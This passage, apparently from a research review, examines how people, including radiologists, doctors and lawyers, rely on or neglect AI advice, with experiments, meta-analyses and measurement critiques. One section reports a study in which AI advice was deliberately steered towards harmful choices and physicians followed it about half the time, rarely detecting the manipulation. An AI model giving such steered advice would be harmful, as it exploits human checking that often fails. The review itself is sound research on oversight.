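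The paper's results with picture puzzles loosely fit this account. A hundred students each solved ten puzzles in which they had to infer a missing shape, and some received written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted 84% of the right answers but corrected only 16% of the wrong ones, perhaps because a verbal argument is hard to check against a picture. The differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant.

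Even for LSAT questions, the evidence that explanations help comes from only 20 students. An earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which also used LSAT questions, found no clear benefit from explanations. The expert explanations in the table come from that work. The results may differ because ChatGPT-5 wrote better explanations than the ones used there.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

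In most of these experiments, people were asked to choose an answer, but in ordinary life they can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how access to a chatbot affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

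Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

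| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| third | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| third | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| fourth | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| fourth | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| fifth | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| fifth | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. The AI therefore led some people to give wrong answers when they would have answered correctly on their own, as well as when they would have admitted they didn't know. The effect was just as large in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

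Financial incentives led people to consult the AI less and to answer more accurately when they had access to it, but they still rarely declined to answer. Under the payment rule, people with the AI in the fourth experiment would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad, and someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has reason to use their answers. The experiments also didn't test an AI that is usually right, in which case declining less often would be an improvement.

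People with the AI seem to have gone wrong by believing that the answers were probably right. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, it makes sense to answer if you are more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, people with money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 with the AI and 38 without it. If these ratings are roughly the probabilities people had in mind, those with the AI were right to answer given what they believed.

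### Newer models and court filings

The choice of questions also limits how far the film experiments' results apply to chatbots in general. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. People using these models would have done better, so the fall to 9.2% is not an estimate of the harm chatbots do in ordinary use.

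Most of the other experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers usually arranged for 40% or 50% of the answers to be wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often they encounter them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, for example if fewer of the explanations contradict themselves. Better models also do not necessarily give more useful confidence figures. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why seeing the probabilities did not help the students.

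Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filings with citations invented by chatbots, treating them as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. Such errors should be among the easiest to catch, because lawyers know their field, have a duty to verify what they file and can look up a cited case. But an invented citation can have plausible parties, a court and a date, just like a real one, so the lawyer can't tell from its form that it needs checking.

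These cases show that experts don't always check a chatbot's output, even when the stakes are high, but they can't be used to estimate how often lawyers are fooled. A count of them would miss every invented citation that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings in which lawyers used a chatbot and removed its errors, which nobody records. The count could rise because more lawyers are careless, more lawyers use chatbots or more opponents check citations.

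## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Unlike most participants in the earlier experiments, professionals have years of practice at the task on which the algorithm advises them, so their own judgement should be worth weighing against the advice. The lawyers who filed invented citations show that experts don't always check the advice, but not how well they judge it when they do. Two experiments seem to conflict on this, since radiologists often followed wrong advice in one and gave good advice too little weight in the other.

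### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard way to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The years of experience in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, and the last column combines the two accuracy figures for the set of 40.

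| Radiologists | Average experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 2.8 years | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| very experienced | 15.2 years | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

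The last column complicates the usual interpretation of this experiment. Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer on 70% of the images, which is better than the two less experienced groups did and about the same as the third. The inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice, but they also failed to benefit from right advice. On average, they got about six of the 28 images with right suggestions wrong and only two or three of the 12 with wrong suggestions right.

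The experiment also can't show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused, because every image came with a suggestion and the radiologists might have misread some of the 12 without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected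 the last group completely, though 30 readings are too few to rule out a small effect.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast among 21 clinicians who judged whether children's records pointed to autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The other published figures imply that these percentages are based on only four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

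### Chest X-rays and good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of each of several conditions. For some cases they saw only the X-ray. For others they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability estimates, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

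The AI's assessments were closer to the specialists' than those of 78% of the radiologists. Before starting, the radiologists read a summary of the AI's performance and looked at 50 examples of its output, and only 16% later called it inaccurate. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did, which shows that they had useful information that the AI lacked.

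Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. This helped when the AI confidently ruled a condition out, but did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped when the radiologists were unsure, but did harm when they had confidently ruled a condition out themselves. On average, these effects cancelled out. Extra information can't harm an ideal user, so the harm in the middle range is evidence that the radiologists combined the AI's probabilities with their own judgment incorrectly.

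To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted a formula on the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

logit(final estimate) = *d* × logit(own estimate) + *b* × ln(*L*)

Here *L* is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. For an ideal user with independent information, *b* and *d* are both 1. In the best-fitting version, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's output roughly a quarter of the weight an ideal user would. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

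In the version that fitted best, radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of what they had already seen. The doctor in the earlier example from Amin and colleagues makes the same mistake by counting an algorithm's reading of the same X-ray as an independent second opinion. Two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

### How the same habit produces both errors

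Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a score that is nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without. The radiologist's estimate rises to 34% under the fitted formula. This could be too low or too high, depending on how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist had already taken into account.

| What the score adds to the radiologist's own reading | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate | Mistake |
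|---|---|---|---|
| all of it is new, so it multiplies the odds by 9 | 69% | 34% | moves too little |
| the radiologist had seen most of it, so it multiplies them by 1.2 | 23% | 34% | moves too far |
| X-rays like this one usually score higher, so it halves them | 11% | 34% | moves the wrong way |

As the third row shows, a score that would be worrying in a random patient can be reassuring when the patient's X-ray shows a shadow that normally gets an even higher score. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's score already reflects the shadow will treat the score as a further warning.

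In about 25% of the experiment's readings, the AI's output taken alone pointed the right way and didn't overstate what it added. Showing it to radiologists brought their estimates 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In 52%, the output pointed the right way but overstated its contribution, and the radiologists' estimates ended about 3 points further from the verdict. In the remaining 23%, it pointed the wrong way, and their estimates ended about 4 points further away.

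The formula also resolves most of the conflict with the mammography experiment. A radiologist who starts at 45% and sees the same score ends at 60%, and so may report a disease that isn't there, despite giving the AI only a quarter of its proper weight. If we look only at cases where the advice was wrong, this radiologist seems to follow it too readily. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on such cases, while Agarwal and colleagues measured the weight given to advice across all cases. People can give advice too little weight in general and still change some correct answers to wrong ones because of it.

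Giving the AI more weight would help only in the first row of the table and would make results worse in the other two, and the radiologists had no way of telling which row they were in. Even so, 48% of them improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would improve, though those with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more.

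Doctors with access to chatbots have shown the same neglect. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might correct a faulty algorithm by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and had no effect on anyone in the second.

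| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, among "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, among "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

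The physicians treated patients according to the AI's labels, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for the group labeled "high sensitivity". An earlier experiment with members of the public had given the same result. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely.

The first of the two mistakes, believing the labels, is partly excusable. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and saw about 19 and 12 recover, respectively. With numbers this small, the recovery rates would often look alike even if the drug worked somewhat better for one group. Nothing in the instructions suggested that the AI might be wrong, and the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable in those circumstances.

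The second mistake, believing in a useless drug, is harder to defend. A typical physician in the second experiment saw about 24 of 35 treated patients recover, and about 18 of 25 untreated ones. Comparing the two groups should have made physicians doubt that the drug did much. The ratings of about 70 for "high sensitivity" patients suggest that many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often patients recovered without the drug. This is a general error in judging cause and effect that would occur without any AI.

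In several earlier experiments, lay people learned from feedback that showed them the right answer. The physicians here saw only an outcome, which is much weaker evidence. A patient who recovers after treatment may have recovered because of it or despite a wrong label, and a single case can't show which. Most of the feedback doctors get at work is like this.

Even explicit feedback may not be enough for clinicians to tell when an algorithm is wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected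 16% of the right ones.

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, so human checking was a poor safeguard against bad advice, but they could partly tell good advice from bad. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. Even before the feedback, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones. Some may have accepted advice they doubted because they had no alternative to offer.

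### Faulty and harmful advice

Several researchers have planted errors in automated advice to see whether physicians catch them. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases about patients with critical brain conditions, with AI advice attached. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

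The gap between these figures probably overstates the harm that an algorithm's ordinary errors would cause. Sound advice may have prevented some harmful decisions, so the rate among physicians with no advice might have been higher than 2.0%. Someone who designs advice to mislead can also choose the most tempting mistake, whereas an algorithm's own errors are not chosen to be tempting. The result is therefore more relevant to sabotage, or to a system with a consistent bias, than to a program that is sometimes wrong.

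A doctor may make the same mistake as an AI without relying on it, because a misleading case can mislead both. Comparison with unaided doctors can therefore considerably change estimates of overreliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations. Physicians could see its suggestions in 140 consultations. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of these, and in 57% of those 51 the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis. In another 120 consultations, the AI ran without physicians seeing its suggestions, and when it was wrong, they made the same mistake 40% of the time. The 16-point difference was not statistically significant, so the AI's real influence might have been anything from negligible to large.

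Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

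Another proposed safeguard is to explain a model's answer, so that a doctor can notice when the model relied on something irrelevant. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) tested this with a systematically biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged nine written cases of sudden breathing failure, and about half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. An ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop. Lead researcher Sarah Jabbour told Michigan Medicine, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that developers still need better ways to show clinicians why a model makes a decision.

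In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. This differs from the LSAT experiment, where ChatGPT-5's explanations helped, perhaps because beginners in medicine don't know enough to find the flaw in a plausible argument.

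Bad advice can also change how doctors manage a patient even when they interpret the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees who read breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk. When the AI was wrong but the trainee still classified the image correctly, the trainee changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. An experiment that recorded only the classification would have missed these errors. The trainees may have thought that a high risk estimate justified caution regardless of what the image showed.

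### Experts who used advice well

In other experiments, advice helped professionals a good deal. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 diagnoses from images taken inside the ear canal, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. With the AI's help, they corrected 384 errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted its recommendation 79% of the time, and 96% of the recommendations they accepted were correct.

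Clinicians did much worse when they rejected the recommendation, reaching the right final diagnosis only 32% of the time. The figure was 42% for professors, 47% for senior trainees and 17% for junior trainees. Clinicians therefore did well mainly because they usually followed an accurate algorithm, and the junior trainees would probably have done better by following it more often.

The endoscopists in the colorectal lesion study that Campagner and colleagues analysed are a better example of discernment, because about four in five of their decisions to override the algorithm were right.

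AI also helps endoscopists with real patients. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which a program marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. With the program, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The trial didn't measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. Sánchez also cites a large Swedish trial in which AI support for mammogram screening, including deciding whether one or two readers should examine each mammogram, increased the number of cancers found.

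Doctors do not need to put much trust in a mark on a colonoscopy screen, because they can move the camera closer and look. Checking a wrong mark takes a few seconds. The colonoscopy aid corrects lapses of attention, which are easy to fix once the doctor is shown where to look. A suggested category for a mammogram gives the radiologist a reason to doubt a reading already made, but nothing new to inspect.

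AI advice may also help doctors most in areas they know least about. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that AI assistance significantly improved the plans that general physicians made for questions usually sent to specialists, even though the best language models still made harmful errors. But relying on AI could erode the skill doctors need to catch such errors. In a before-and-after comparison that Sánchez cites, doctors' rate of finding adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The comparison had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the decline AI caused.

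### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how often researchers made the advice wrong. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, an early pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI results. Right advice raised their accuracy by 13 points in everyday cases, and wrong advice lowered it by 24 points while making them more confident. If these effects hold generally, an AI that is right half the time lowers accuracy by about 5 points, one that is right about 65% of the time leaves it unchanged, and one that is right 90% of the time raises it by about 9. The break-even rate is similar for psychiatric prescribing. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, right recommendations raised the accuracy of antidepressant choices from 36%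 to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance, and wrong ones lowered it to 30%.

The same doctors, behaving in the same way, can look gullible in one experiment and sensible in another, depending on how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in 30% of the main mammograms and 52% of the cases given to nurses and physicians. Both rates are high for a commercial product. Wrong advice does more harm per case than right advice does good, partly because doctors are often right already, which leaves right advice with less to correct.

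Some researchers also built up participants' trust in the AI before showing them wrong suggestions. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and the one with nurses and physicians began with four. Participants could reasonably have concluded from this misleading evidence that the AI was good. The chest X-ray experiment had no such run, so its radiologists learned about the AI from its real record. This may help explain why they trusted it less, but none of these experiments varied only the opening run.

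The experiments on written cases and old images all had low stakes, since no patient could suffer. This is an obvious objection to them, but the best evidence on it is reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Their participants also did about as well as the hospital radiologists who had read the same X-rays for real patients.

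Laboratory experiments don't show how professionals' use of an algorithm changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used a program in their daily work to detect blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with the program fell sharply at first and then levelled off, and they still differed widely from one another after years of use. The initial fall could mean that they learned when the program was right or that they stopped questioning it.

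In some fields, it is unclear which advice is wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians treating complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without AI chose a treatment that a panel of five experts considered optimal in only 47% of decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians with identical information about a simulated patient prescribed widely different doses, and they changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. When experts disagree this much, a doctor who moves towards an algorithm's suggestion may be deferring to it or correcting an unusual habit.

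Expertise did not fully protect the pilots in the icing simulators either, even though they got feedback much faster than a radiologist, who may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

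## What pooled experiments show, and how design shapes the answer

AI advice helped ear specialists and endoscopists, made no difference on average to radiologists reading chest X-rays, and misled many people answering film trivia. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and learn when it changes.

### The average shortfall

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

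| People with AI, compared with | Comparisons | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| people alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of people or AI alone | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the better party, where that was the AI | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| the better party, where that was people | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

On average, AI helped people, but leaving the task to the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have produced better results. The shortfall was 0.27 for decisions, as opposed to creative tasks, and 0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

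To explain the reversal in the last two rows, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they went from 81% to 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

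However, much of the reversal follows from the definition. Where people alone outperform the AI, they only have to beat their own unaided score. People with AI did this in both groups of experiments, and they gained more where the AI was stronger (0.74 against 0.40). The hotel-review participants gained 14 points, more than the bird-watchers' nine, but they had to reach 73% to match the AI. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that skilled people judge advice better. It does show that people can benefit from an AI weaker than themselves, which they wouldn't if they switched to its answers at random.

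*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, covers generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall estimate uses only 171 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone, and it drops to 0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed. The automated method may also have introduced errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is not limited to older AI.

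### Confidence displays and explanations

Confidence displays and explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. The average effect was −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they didn't. It was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features.

That conclusion is too strong for this kind of evidence. The figures mostly compare different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so those differences could easily obscure a modest benefit. A feature that helps in some settings and harms in others would also average out to nearly nothing. This may be true of explanations, which helped students with law school questions but made people accept more wrong answers to factual ones. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people when the AI's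 advice came with an explanation. They treat this result as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

### What the average leaves out

The average depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run. In the 2024 analysis, comparisons in which the AI outperformed people were about twice as common as the reverse. Giving the two sets of comparisons equal weight would put the average near zero (−0.04). As AI improves, it will outperform people more often, so the average shortfall could grow even if people get no worse at judging advice.

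The results also vary far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Vaccaro and colleagues estimate, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and about four in ten are positive. People with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone in 44% of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, though some of these results were probably due to luck.

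*g* also doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Some experiments tested people on 500 images and others on 15. If everyone had a true accuracy of 75%, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points on 15 images and 2 points on 500. A three-point loss in accuracy would then produce a *g* of about −0.3 in the short test and −1.5 in the long one.

### Feedback and learning

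Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the design of each experiment in the 74 papers behind that average. People typically completed 30 trials in one session with no practice, and only ten papers included feedback on the right answers.

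| Experiments | Comparisons | Average *g* against the better party | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| with explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| with explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated benefit of feedback was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among experiments with explanations it was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. (The last two rows total 172 comparisons, while the 2024 analysis lists 142 with explanations, so one of the counts may be wrong.)

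This idea is plausible but has little support. None of the 74 papers varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations. In one of those four, by Bansal and colleagues, the participants and the AI were about equally accurate, so they had more to gain from working together, with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time, and the direction of the results held, but these adjustments don't account for how close people and the AI were in accuracy.

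Experiments outside this collection that did vary feedback provide better evidence. People who saw the right answers learned to resist a chatbot that was always wrong. But in the algorithm aversion experiments, feedback also turned people against a model that performed better than they did. The pooled figures may understate learning, because most papers average over all trials, including those before people had learned anything. In three datasets with trial-by-trial results, Berger and colleagues found that people came to rely more on a better AI only when they had informative signals about it.

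Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reaches a similar view from a survey of economic experiments, which usually pay participants for their choices and don't deceive them. Feedback about performance tended to improve reliance more than technical explanations did. In experiments on hiring, explaining how an algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not increase acceptance of it, but showing managers their own errors made them delegate more decisions to it. Feedback has limits here too, since investors struggled to tell a skilful algorithm from a lucky one. Irlenbusch selected the studies and did not pool their results, so the survey is better evidence of what can affect reliance than of how often it does.

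Missing feedback is a flaw if an experiment is meant to show what people could learn under good conditions, because it leads to an underestimate. But it may be realistic for much professional work.

### How the measure changes the verdict

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the algorithm is right in 80, including 24 of the 38 where it disagrees with the user. One user settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, and another always follows the algorithm. Neither can tell right advice from wrong. The table shows how both score on measures that Raees and Papangelis found in their 22 experiments.

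| Measure | Experiments using it | Coin-tosser | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| final answer is right | 16 | 75% | 80% |
| final answer agrees with the algorithm | 8 | 81% | 100% |
| accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 13 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| switches to right advice after a wrong first answer | 10 | 12 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| keeps a right first answer against wrong advice | 9 | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

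The follower scores better on accuracy and on accepting right advice, but worse on overreliance and on resisting wrong advice. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could call the change from coin-tosser to follower a success or a failure, depending on the measure. Neither person distinguishes right advice from wrong. The coin-tosser switches half the time and the follower every time, whether the advice is right or wrong. Seeing this requires comparing how often each person switches to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice.

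*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the same problem in a real experiment. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the two assessments separately. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change what participants did. Appropriate reliance, scored by final decisions, rose, but the increase was just short of statistical significance. Participants more often followed an AI that was usually right, but they were no better at spotting its errors.

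Many experiments can't separate these effects because they never record a first answer. In 236 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 analysis, people saw the AI's output while deciding. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this by using a control group to estimate how people would have answered without AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even a recorded first answer doesn't help when it matches the advice.

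*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure reliance and test only whether people do better with AI than without it. This comparison makes the research look much more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found positive results in 86%. These results included time saved and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and the comparison was usually with people alone, so the high success rate is compatible with the pooled shortfall. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, only six checked whether it matched how well the AI performed.

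### When participants could not have known better

Researchers can also blame participants for errors that no one could have avoided. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, propose testing whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of these, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only ten of those 39 studies passed the test in at least one condition.

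An imagined experiment on booking flights illustrates the problem. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but they aren't told how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence figure whose meaning is unclear. They lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down an on-time one.

The missing base rate can reverse the best choice. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is 80% likely to happen, and the participant should not book. If only 5% are delayed, the AI correctly flags 4 flights in every 100 and wrongly flags 19, so a predicted delay is only 17% likely to happen, and the participant should ignore the warning. Someone who guesses the wrong base rate will make many errors that look like overreliance or underreliance.

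An experiment that fails the test can still show that one display leads people to follow more wrong advice than another, but not that they reasoned badly, because the researchers have no standard of good reasoning to compare them with. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how often each outcome occurs and how their answers will be scored, or letting them learn the odds from enough examples. Many users of real products also lack this information, so an experiment that withholds it may still predict their errors but lead researchers to misidentify the cause.

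### Frequent errors, invented systems and low stakes

Researchers often make an AI err more than a commercial product would, as in the mammography experiment. The extra errors make its advice look more harmful, but they also make the AI easier to beat, so people and AI together look better when compared with whichever of the two performs better alone.

Simulated AI systems are a smaller concern than they may seem. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.15 for simulated systems, −0.02 for deep learning models and −0.59 for simpler models. The interval for simulated systems runs from −0.64 to 0.35, so their results could be better or worse than those for real systems. The newer analysis excluded simulated systems and still found a shortfall.

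The effect of low stakes is harder to assess because the pooled experiments include no high-stakes group for comparison. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons came from artificial laboratory or online settings. No participants had to handle several tasks at once, as a pilot or a nurse on a busy ward must. Participants earned more for better performance in 141 comparisons and had no such incentive in 88. The papers did not report this information for the other 141.

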